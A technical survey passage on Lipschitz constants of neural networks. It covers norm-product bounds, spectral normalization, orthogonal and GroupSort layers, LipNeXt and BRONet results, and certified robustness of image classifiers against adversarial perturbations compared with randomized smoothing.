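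These methods don't give a proven bound if the norm estimates are too small. Miyato and colleagues found that their normalized layers had norms of about 1 to 1.05, so the product over ten layers could reach 1.63. For convolutions, they use the norm of the reshaped kernel, as do Yoshida and Miyato. Gouk and colleagues call this norm a loose upper bound, but the three-pixel example showed that it is an upper bound only after it is multiplied by the kernel width.

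### What the first experiments showed

In 2017, Yoshida and Miyato penalized layer norms during training to try to improve image classifiers' accuracy on new data. They tested four combinations of network and dataset. With batches of 4,096 images, the penalty gave the best test accuracy on all four. On one CIFAR-100 network, it reached 69.7 percent, compared with 67.1 percent for weight decay and 63.9 percent with neither. With batches of 64, weight decay was slightly better on two of the four.

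In 2018, Miyato and colleagues applied spectral normalization to generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator makes images and a discriminator tries to distinguish them from real ones. A discriminator that separates the two perfectly can have a gradient of zero, leaving the generator with nothing to learn from. On CIFAR-10, spectral normalization gave an inception score, a measure of image quality and variety, of 7.42, compared with 6.41 for weight clipping and 7.40 for a penalty that pushed all singular values towards 1. On ImageNet, GANs without normalization collapsed early in training, while spectrally normalized ones produced recognizable images.

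The Lipschitz guarantee may not be the main reason for this success. Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2020) show in *Why Spectral Normalization Stabilizes GANs* that the method prevents gradients from exploding or vanishing, much as a well-chosen initialization does at the start of training. They also report that stricter versions of spectral normalization perform poorly without tuning.

Gouk and colleagues compared projection with the penalty on VGG19, a plain convolutional network, and on a wide residual network. The table shows test accuracy averaged over five runs.

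| Network and data | Neither | Penalty | Projection in ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 90.4% | 90.1% | 92.6% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 65.5% | 65.3% | 68.3% |
| Wide residual, CIFAR-10 | 95.1% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Wide residual, CIFAR-100 | 77.9% | 77.9% | 79.0% |

Better accuracy on new images doesn't imply a useful robustness guarantee. Capping the norm of each of 19 layers at 2 still allows a norm product of $2^{19}$, or 524,288.

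### Over-regularization

The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ computes $|x|$, which has slope −1 or 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The network's incoming weights form the column (1, −1) and its outgoing weights form the row (1, 1). Each has norm $\sqrt2$, so the norm product is 2.

No other weights do better with one hidden layer. If neuron $i$ has incoming weight $w_i$ and outgoing weight $a_i$, the slope of the output changes by $|a_iw_i|$ in size where the neuron switches. The slope of $|x|$ jumps by 2 at zero, so these changes must add up to at least 2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

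$$\|a\|\,\|w\|\ge\sum_i|a_iw_i|\ge2.$$

For the tent, whose slope jumps by 4, the same argument gives a minimum norm product of 4, which the original weights already achieve.

Penalizing the bound can shrink a function more than penalizing its true Lipschitz constant. Suppose we fit a two-neuron ReLU network without biases to $|x|$ at $x=1$ and $x=-1$, and the loss is half the mean squared error. Adding $\lambda$ times the true constant to the loss reduces the slope from 1 to $1-\lambda$. Adding $\lambda$ times the norm product instead reduces it to $1-2\lambda$, because the product includes both neurons although only one is active at a time. With $\lambda=0.1$, the slopes are 0.9 and 0.8.

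In ℓ∞, a ReLU network of any depth needs a norm product of at least 2 to represent $|x|$. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) prove this in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* with a quantity they call intrinsic variability. For a function of one variable, it is the total amount by which the slope changes, plus the absolute slopes at the far left and far right. It is 2 for the input $x$ and $2+1+1=4$ for $|x|$. ReLU never increases it, and a weight matrix multiplies the largest value among a layer's units by at most the matrix's ℓ∞ norm, which is its largest absolute row sum. The output's intrinsic variability is therefore at most twice the norm product, so reaching 4 requires a product of at least 2.

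Functions with more turns need larger norm products. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and $m$ turns has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its ℓ∞ norm product is at least $m+1$. For $r$ composed copies of the tent, the minimum product is $4^r$, which the original weights attain. The true Lipschitz constant is $2^r$, so no choice of ReLU weights can remove the exponential gap.

Huster and colleagues extend their result to ℓ2 by assuming that a matrix's ℓ2 norm never exceeds its ℓ∞ norm, which is false in general, as the earlier matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 0) shows. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) prove a separate theorem for ℓ2 in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*. If every layer of a ReLU network has spectral norm at most 1 and the scalar output has gradient norm 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by each layer in turn, and no layer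 can lengthen it. For the gradient to keep length 1, no ReLU that is off can zero a nonzero entry, so every neuron that affects the output must always be on.

Huster and colleagues saw a similar conflict between fitting and certification when they penalized the norm product of a network with 500 hidden neurons on MNIST. A moderate penalty enlarged the certified perturbations, but strengthening it reduced accuracy and eventually stopped enlarging them. The network performed similarly on training and test images, which suggests underfitting.

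The data allow stronger certificates than these. For 95 percent of the digit images, the nearest image of a different digit is at least 4.06 away in Euclidean distance. A function with a small enough Lipschitz constant could therefore protect these images against perturbations of up to half that distance, 2.03, although it might not work on new images.

### Sorting activations and orthogonal layers

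Anil and colleagues avoid the obstacle by replacing ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts neurons within groups and so preserves the gradient's length. With groups of two, GroupSort is the MaxMin activation, which sends $(a,b)$ to $(\max(a,b),\min(a,b))$.

A MaxMin network can compute $|x|$ with a norm product of 1. The first weight matrix, the column $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, maps $x$ to $(x,-x)/\sqrt2$, and MaxMin turns this into $(|x|,-|x|)/\sqrt2$. The second, the row $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, maps that to $|x|$. Both matrices have norm 1.

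The weight matrices must also preserve the gradient's length. Spectral normalization doesn't ensure this, because it sets the largest singular value to 1 but lets the others stay small. Anil and colleagues prove that if a network with layer norms of at most 1 has gradient norm 1 almost everywhere, we can replace its weights with matrices whose singular values are all 1 without changing the function. The table lists ways to build suitable layers from a freely trainable matrix $V$, which must be square for the exponential and Cayley methods.

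| Construction | Weight matrix | Singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | $V/\lVert V\rVert$ | largest is 1 |
| Björck iteration | repeat $V\leftarrow\frac12V(3I-V^\top V)$ | approach 1 |
| Exponential | $\exp(V-V^\top)$ | all 1 |
| Cayley transform | $(I+Z)^{-1}(I-Z)$ with $Z=V-V^\top$ | all 1 |
| Inverse square root | $(VV^\top)^{-1/2}V$ | all 1 |
| Almost-orthogonal layer | $V\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\sum_j\lvert V^\top V\rvert_{ij}\big)^{-1/2}$ | at most 1 |

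Björck iteration is safer to stop early than power iteration, because if the matrix starts with norm at most 1, no singular value exceeds 1 at any step, apart from rounding error. Each step replaces a singular value $s$ with $s(3-s^2)/2$, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Anil and colleagues use two or three steps during training and at least 15 at the end.

Björck layers and the MaxMin activation both helped networks learn to estimate the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, between real digits and a GAN's output. A 1-Lipschitz network can only underestimate this distance, apart from sampling error, so a higher estimate is better. ReLU with spectral normalization gave 0.95. Replacing spectral normalization with Björck layers raised the estimate to 1.40, replacing ReLU with MaxMin raised it to 1.36, and doing both raised it to 2.16.

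Anil and colleagues also proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any scalar 1-Lipschitz function arbitrarily well. Their proof limits the ℓ∞ norm of every layer except the first, where it limits a different norm. They left the case of spectral norms open. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves similar results for residual networks.

Orthogonal layers now need little extra computation. On ImageNet, the orthogonal convolution in Boissin and colleagues' *Orthogonium* library takes at most 1.13 times as long as an ordinary one. The library replaces batch normalization with a layer that subtracts running means but doesn't rescale by the variance.

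### Training on a tighter bound

Another solution is to keep ReLU and train on a bound that accounts for it. For the two-neuron version of $|x|$, the LipLT bound is $\frac12\cdot0+\frac12\cdot2=1$, which is exact. In the fitting example, penalizing this bound would reduce the slope only to $1-\lambda$.

Fazlyab and colleagues build LipLT into a loss that rewards large certified distances. For an image with correct class $y$ and class scores $z_i$, the certified radius is

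$$R=\min_{i\ne y}\frac{z_y-z_i}{L_{yi}}$$

where $L_{yi}$ is the LipLT bound on the difference between the two scores. The loss adds a term to cross-entropy that decreases as a smoothed version of $R$ grows. Training can therefore widen the gap between scores or make that gap less sensitive to the input.

Limiting the LipLT bound allows weights that a comparable limit on the norm product would exclude. On the MNIST network trained with this loss, the average norm product over pairs of classes was about four times the average LipLT bound, so reducing the product to the LipLT value would have required smaller or differently arranged weights.

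Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, go further by building the LipSDP inequality into the weights. Their sandwich layer is

$$h(x)=\sqrt2\,A^\top\Psi\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}Bx+b\big),\qquad AA^\top+BB^\top=I,$$

where $\Psi$ is a positive diagonal matrix. A version of the Cayley transform produces $A$ and $B$ from free parameters, so ordinary gradient descent works without projections.

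To see that the layer is 1-Lipschitz, note that $\Psi$ and $\Psi^{-1}$ cancel in the Jacobian, leaving $2A^\top DB$ with activation mask $D$. For unit vectors $g$ and $v$, let $p=Ag$ and $q=Bv$. Since the mask entries $d_i$ lie between 0 and 1,

$$g^\top(2A^\top DB)v=\sum_i2d_ip_iq_i\le\tfrac12\sum_i(p_i+q_i)^2=\tfrac12\|Ag+Bv\|^2\le1.$$

The last step uses $AA^\top+BB^\top=I$, which means that the combined matrix $(A\;\,B)$ has norm 1.

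The function $|x|$ fits this form with $\Psi=I$, $B=(1,-1)^\top/\sqrt2$, and an $A$ whose first column is $(1,1)^\top/\sqrt2$ and whose second column is zero. The first output is then $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and the second is zero. The layer is provably 1-Lipschitz, although the norms of its two weight matrices multiply to 2.

Wang and Manchester prove that their parameterization produces exactly the plain networks that LipSDP certifies at a chosen bound. These include every plain network whose norm product meets that bound, since LipSDP is never looser than the norm product. They report that sandwich layers improved both accuracy under attack and certified accuracy over earlier methods. But LipSDP can still be loose, so the parameterization excludes some networks whose true constant meets the bound. Fazlyab and colleagues point out that it can't handle skip connections.

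### Does training narrow the gap?

Controlling the norms during training can bring the norm product much closer to the true constant. Anil and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers with orthogonal weights and a guaranteed constant of 10. The ReLU network's Jacobian norms on the training data reached about 8, so the bound was at most about 25 percent too large. The GroupSort network came closer to 10. The gap was far wider for Khromov and Singh's unconstrained ResNet50, but that network was also much larger and deeper.

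Part of the improvement for ReLU may come from the network becoming more linear. As Anil and colleagues lowered the cap, more neurons stayed on for most inputs, and in the worst case about 10 percent were always on. A ReLU network must become linear for its gradient to have the full norm almost everywhere, but its bound can be exact without this, since the network needs to reach the full slope at only one input.

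The LipLT experiments are less direct evidence because Fazlyab and colleagues didn't measure the true Lipschitz constants. The norm product nearly matched the LipLT bound after training on the norm product, but was several times larger after training on LipLT. Without the true constants, we can't tell which kind of training brings its own bound closer to the true value. Norm caps alone don't guarantee a small bound in a deep network, since the transformers with capped norms still had a bound of $10^{264}$.

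### Learned world models and other current uses

A learned world model is a network that predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. A planner runs the model repeatedly to predict several steps ahead. If the model's Lipschitz constant is 1.5, an error in the state could grow by a factor of $1.5^{10}\approx58$ over ten steps.

Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, uses projection for a different reason. The planner replaces the model with a linear approximation around its current plan, improves the plan, and repeats. This works well only if the Jacobian changes slowly. Younger smooths MaxMin by replacing $|a-b|$ with $\sqrt{(a-b)^2+\delta^2}$. With $n$ affine layers whose norms are at most $c_1,\dots,c_n$, the Jacobian then changes at a rate of at most

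$$\frac{\sqrt2}{\delta}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^nc_i\Big)\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\prod_{j\le i}c_j.$$

The norm product therefore helps to limit the error of the linear approximation.

In 18 of 20 comparisons on two simulated navigation tasks, the planner reached its limit of 40 iterations less often with a bounded model than with an unbounded one. On the easier task, it reached the limit on 33 to 44 percent of steps without a bound and on 2 to 29 percent with a bound of 1.5. The bound didn't reduce the reward. However, Younger trained only one model per setting, so differences between training runs could explain some of the improvement.

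Other results suggest that limiting a norm isn't always what makes a world model stable. *Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (2026) tests a visual planning model whose main transition matrix has a spectral norm below 1. Over twenty steps, the measured growth was 4.28-fold with this constraint, 4.42-fold without it, and 8.74-fold for an earlier model, so most of the improvement must have come from something else in the design. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Asadi and colleagues in which an intermediate norm cap gave the best planning results. In its own experiments, making the learned dynamics shrink distances was neither necessary nor sufficient for better planning.

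Researchers also use these methods for scientific computing. *Deep Invertible Autoencoders for Dimensionality Reduction of Dynamical Systems* (2026) applies spectral normalization to networks that compress simulations, and *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (2026) uses GroupSort networks with a fixed Lipschitz bound to solve partial differential equations.

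## What robustness do norm products certify?

Once a network has a Lipschitz bound, certifying a prediction takes one forward pass and one division. The forward pass gives the margin, which is the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores. The Lipschitz bound limits how much a perturbation of a given size can shrink that gap.

### From a margin to a radius

Let $F_y$ be the highest score, $F_i$ a rival's score, and $L$ a Euclidean Lipschitz bound for the whole vector of scores. A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ moves this vector by at most $L\varepsilon$. It closes the gap fastest by lowering $F_y$ and raising $F_i$ equally, each by $L\varepsilon/\sqrt2$, so the gap shrinks by at most $\sqrt2L\varepsilon$. No perturbation shorter than

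$$R=\frac{F_y-\max_{i\ne y}F_i}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

can therefore change the predicted class. Brau and colleagues give the general version for an ℓp norm at both input and output, which replaces $\sqrt2$ with $2^{1/q}$, where $1/p+1/q=1$. The factor is 1 for ℓ1 and 2 for ℓ∞.

If the margin is 2, the certified radius is about 1.41 when $L=1$ and about 0.0014 when $L=1{,}000$. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, each step is about 0.0039, so the smaller radius doesn't cover changing even one pixel by one step.

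### Bounding each pair of scores

The factor $\sqrt2$ assumes that a perturbation can push any two scores in opposite directions at full strength. The last layer's weights often rule this out. If $w_i$ is the row of weights for class $i$ and $L'$ bounds the network before the last layer, the gap $F_y-F_i$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L'\|w_y-w_i\|$. The radius becomes

$$R=\min_{i\ne y}\frac{F_y-F_i}{L'\,\|w_y-w_i\|}.$$

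Tsuzuku and colleagues used this version in their 2018 experiments. It is never worse than the simple formula with $L=L'\|W\|$, because the difference between two rows of $W$ has norm at most $\sqrt2\,\|W\|$.

The refined radius can be much larger. For two classes with rows (10, 1) and (10, −1), a margin of 2 and $L'=1$, the matrix has norm $\sqrt{200}$, so the simple formula gives a radius of $2/20=0.1$. The rows differ by (0, 2), so the refined radius is $2/2=1$. It is larger because the shared weight of 10 changes both scores equally and so cannot affect which one is higher.

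### Why ordinary training gives useless certificates

Multiplying the last layer's weights by 10 multiplies both the margin and the Lipschitz bound by 10, so the certified radius stays the same, but the usual cross-entropy loss falls on every correctly classified image. Ordinary training therefore favors large margins without penalizing the steepness that produces them. Brau and colleagues show an image on which an ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 that vanishes within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network certifies a radius of 0.24 around the same image.

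The norm product can fail to certify a network because the bound is loose as well as because the network is steep, and on digits looseness is the main reason. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, attacked an ordinarily trained digit classifier with perturbations of length up to 0.3. The network classified 96.9 percent of test images correctly under attack, but the norm product certified none of them. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of length 36/255 (about 0.14), an ordinarily trained network classified 31.9 percent correctly under attack, and the norm product again certified none.

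Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated the sources of the gap between certified radii and attack lengths on another digit classifier. The median certified radius was 0.012, while the median successful attack had length 0.97. The norm product was about 40 times the largest gradient found anywhere. Using a local constant instead of the global one would have increased the certified radius by only another 13 percent, and the remaining factor in the gap was 1.8. These factors are estimates because the largest gradient found is only a lower bound on the true constant.

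### Training on the certificate

Tsuzuku and colleagues solve this with Lipschitz-margin training, which puts the bound $L$ into the loss. Before computing the loss, it adds $\sqrt2\,cL$ to every score except the correct one, where $c$ is the desired radius. Suppose the correct class scores 3, its rival scores 1, and $c=1$. With $L=1$, the rival's score rises to 2.41 and the image still counts as correct. With $L=2$, it rises to 3.83 and the image counts as an error. Scaling up the scores no longer helps, because the added term grows with them.

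On the digit classifier, this raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02, which is larger than the typical attack that fooled the ordinary network. The norm product also became much tighter, at only 1.42 times the largest gradient found.

Tsuzuku and colleagues tested attacks of length 0.5 on a 16-layer residual network for photographs of house numbers, and found that penalizing large weights protected it much less than Lipschitz-margin training did. Accuracy under attack was 21.0 percent with weight decay, 20.4 percent with the spectral-norm penalty and 55.1 percent with Lipschitz-margin training. The spectral-norm penalty did not cover the batch normalization layers or encourage larger margins. Lipschitz-margin training lowered accuracy without attacks from 98.3 to 96.4 percent, and its median certified radius was only about 0.03.

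GloRo networks, which Leino and colleagues introduced, add one extra class meaning "not certifiable". If $y$ is the predicted class, the score of the extra class is

$$\max_{i\ne y}\,(F_i+\varepsilon L_{yi}),$$

where $L_{yi}$ bounds how fast the gap between classes $y$ and $i$ can change. The prediction has a certificate at radius $\varepsilon$ exactly when the extra class loses. No training image carries the extra label, so ordinary cross-entropy training penalizes every prediction that lacks a certificate.

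With this training, the plain norm product did better than methods that used tighter bounds. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.14, the GloRo network reached 58.4 percent certified accuracy, compared with 51.3 percent for a network trained with local Lipschitz bounds and 50.9 percent for one trained with a convex relaxation of the whole network. Certifying the full test set took 0.4 seconds for the GloRo network, 5.8 seconds with local bounds, and 42 minutes with the convex relaxation.

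### Can a global bound be enough?

Leino and colleagues prove that using a global bound need not be a disadvantage, even though local constants are never larger than the global one. Suppose local bounds certify a finite set of points at radius $\varepsilon$. Any two of these points with different classes must be more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, because otherwise their midpoint would have to belong to both classes.

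For two classes, we can label every location with the class of its nearest data point. Let $g$ be the distance to the border between the classes, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving the input changes $g$ by at most the length of the move, so $g$ is 1-Lipschitz everywhere. Each data point is more than $\varepsilon$ from the border, so the global constant of 1 certifies all of them at radius $\varepsilon$.

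The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a function, or that its norm product will be close to 1. On the CIFAR-10 GloRo network, the norm product gave a bound of 15.8, and a search found slopes of up to 11.0. Leino and colleagues calculate that using 11.0 as the bound would raise certified accuracy from 58 to 64 percent. Since 11.0 is a lower bound on the true global Lipschitz constant, using the exact constant would raise certified accuracy by at most six points.

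### 1-Lipschitz architectures

*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) brought deterministic certificates to ImageNet with LiResNet, a residual network whose training loss penalizes the product of its blocks' Lipschitz bounds. Other networks fix the norm of every layer at 1 or below, so training only has to increase the margins. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), Lai, Huang and colleagues built BRONet from orthogonal convolutions. They argue that Lipschitz networks have too little capacity to give every image a large margin, so they use a loss that stops rewarding margins that are already large.

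*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the strongest deterministic results here. The table gives accuracies in percent, with certified accuracy at Euclidean radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. "Extra" marks networks trained with additional images from a diffusion model, and AOL is a network of almost-orthogonal layers.

| Data | Model | Parameters | Clean | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
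| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256M | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68M | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | AOL | 136M | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-10, extra | LipNeXt | 512M | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-10, extra | BRONet | 68M | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256M | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68M | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
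| CIFAR-100, extra | LipNeXt | 512M | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| CIFAR-100, extra | BRONet | 68M | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256M | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 75M | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |

On CIFAR-10, training data matters as much as model size. Without extra generated images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy at radius 0.14 from 71.2 to 73.2 percent but lowered it at radius 0.42 from 45.9 to 43.3 percent. Adding the generated images raised the larger model's certified accuracy to 79.2 percent at radius 0.14 and 54.9 percent at radius 0.42.

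For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate models for radii of 0.14 and 1.

| Model | Parameters | Clean, 0.14 model | Certified at 0.14 | Clean, 1.0 model | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | 2B | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| LipNeXt | 1B | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| BRONet, extra | 86M | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| BRONet | 86M | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| LiResNet | 51M | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |

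At the smaller radius, the largest LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of a BRONet trained with extra images and about a twentieth of the parameters. The gain from scale is clearer at radius 1, although LiResNet is the only other model compared there.

### What allowed the networks to grow

Most earlier constructions turn a freely trainable matrix into an orthogonal one and differentiate through that step, which takes a lot of computation. LipNeXt instead updates the orthogonal matrix $X$ directly, multiplying it by a small rotation $\exp(A)$ with $A^\top=-A$. Large models use small learning rates, so $A$ is small and a few terms of the series $I+A+\frac12A^2+\cdots$ are enough to approximate $\exp(A)$.

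Stopping at $A^2$ makes the singular values slightly larger than 1, because the product of $I+A+\frac12A^2$ with its transpose is $I+\frac14A^4$. LipNeXt stops there only when the Frobenius norm of $A$ is below 0.05, which limits the error to less than one part in a million per step. But these errors accumulate and could make the Lipschitz bound too low, so the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every epoch.

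LipNeXt also avoids convolutions. Hu and colleagues state that a single-channel convolution with circular padding preserves all lengths only if its kernel has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift, possibly with a sign flip. This is true when the image is sufficiently larger than the kernel, but on a circle of three pixels the kernel $(2,2,-1)/3$ also preserves length. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.14 fell from 73.2 to 53.6 percent.

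Both choices reduce training to operations that run well in 16-bit arithmetic. BRONet's convolutions need Fourier transforms with complex numbers, and LiResNet sometimes overflowed in 16-bit arithmetic. On one machine with eight GPUs, LipNeXt with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per ImageNet epoch, and BRONet with 86 million took 10.5 minutes. Brau and colleagues caution that the Lipschitz constant of a network trained this way depends on the accuracy of this arithmetic, and Murray's false certificates show that rounding can matter.

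Increasing width improved certified accuracy more reliably than increasing depth. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, widening a 32-layer LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 percent. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers at a width of 2,048 left accuracy at that radius at about 27 percent.

Inside LipNeXt's blocks, the norm product equals the Lipschitz constant because every part preserves length. The parts are orthogonal matrices, shifts, and an activation that takes the absolute value of three-quarters of the channels.

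### Randomized smoothing

The main alternative for Euclidean perturbations gives any classifier a Lipschitz bound without constraining its layers. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and predicts the class that wins the most votes. If the two leading classes win with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the certified radius is

$$R=\frac\sigma2\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

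where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, the radius is 1.16. Brau and colleagues explain that this is also a Lipschitz certificate, because $\Phi^{-1}$ of a smoothed probability has a constant of at most $1/\sigma$ whatever the original network is. Depth therefore doesn't loosen it.

The disadvantage is that the program can only estimate the probabilities from samples, so each certificate has a small chance of being false, usually set at 0.1 percent. A norm-product certificate has no such chance of error if the computed bound is correct. Sampling is also slow. In Leino and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, smoothing had a certified accuracy of 64.2 percent, against 58.4 percent for the GloRo network, but took over ten hours to certify the test set.

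Smoothing still achieves much higher certified accuracy on ImageNet. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports 56.1 percent for smoothing at radius 0.14, using 2,000 forward passes per image, compared with 35.0 percent for LiResNet, using one. Smoothing's lead shrinks from 21 points to 15 when it is compared with LipNeXt, which reaches 41.2 percent, although the architectures differ.

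Zargarbashi and colleagues also cut the certification step to one pass by weakening the guarantee. Their method limits how often, on average over future inputs, it approves a prediction that an attacker has changed. With the limit at 5 percent, it approved predictions for 56.1 percent of inputs, whether or not the predictions were correct, compared with 70.1 percent for full smoothing. Choosing the predicted class still took 50 passes.

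### Objections and replies

The certified radii are small. A perturbation of length 36/255 can change one number in a CIFAR-10 image by 36 brightness steps, or 1,296 of its 3,072 numbers by one step each. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 numbers, so even a radius of 1 allows changes of only about two-thirds of a step if every number changes equally. Larger radii are possible on easier data, such as digits, where the GloRo classifier had a certified accuracy of 62.8 percent at radius 1.58, compared with 59.1 percent for smoothing. On ImageNet at radius 1, the best LipNeXt certifies a correct answer on fewer than a quarter of images.

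**Certification lowers accuracy.** Without norm control, Gouk and colleagues' wide residual network reached 95.1 percent on CIFAR-10 and 77.9 percent on CIFAR-100. The best LipNeXt models reach 92.7 and 63.6 percent, with the help of generated images. Requiring a larger radius lowers accuracy further. On ImageNet, clean accuracy drops from 57.0 to 41.0 percent. However, the theorem about separated data implies that robustness doesn't force errors on any finite set of well-separated points. More data can also help, but Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds only about 5 percent to certified accuracy. At that rate, a gain of 20 points would take about 16 times as much data.

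**The guarantee covers one norm.** Converting a Euclidean radius to ℓ∞ divides it by $\sqrt n$ for $n$ input numbers. Tsuzuku and colleagues' median radius of 1.02 on digits becomes 0.036, while a method designed for ℓ∞ certified more than 94 percent of images at a radius of 0.1. Leino and colleagues found the norm product too loose when computed directly in ℓ∞. However, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) cites work in which converted smoothing certificates matched or beat the best ℓ∞ results. The argument also extends to other distances. Brau and colleagues describe a text classifier whose certificate counts edits to the input. Moving an image sideways by one pixel can be a large change in every ℓp norm, so an ℓp certificate may not cover it.

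A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. If a network confidently mistakes a cat for a dog, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every nearby image. Certified accuracy counts only correctly classified images, but this requires labels, which a deployed system doesn't have. A certificate can still help detect an attack. Suppose an attacker changes the predicted class by moving an image a distance of at most $\varepsilon$. The altered image can't receive a valid certificate at radius $\varepsilon$, because the original lies within that distance and has a different predicted class. A system that rejects uncertified inputs will therefore reject the altered image, along with every unaltered input whose margin is too small.
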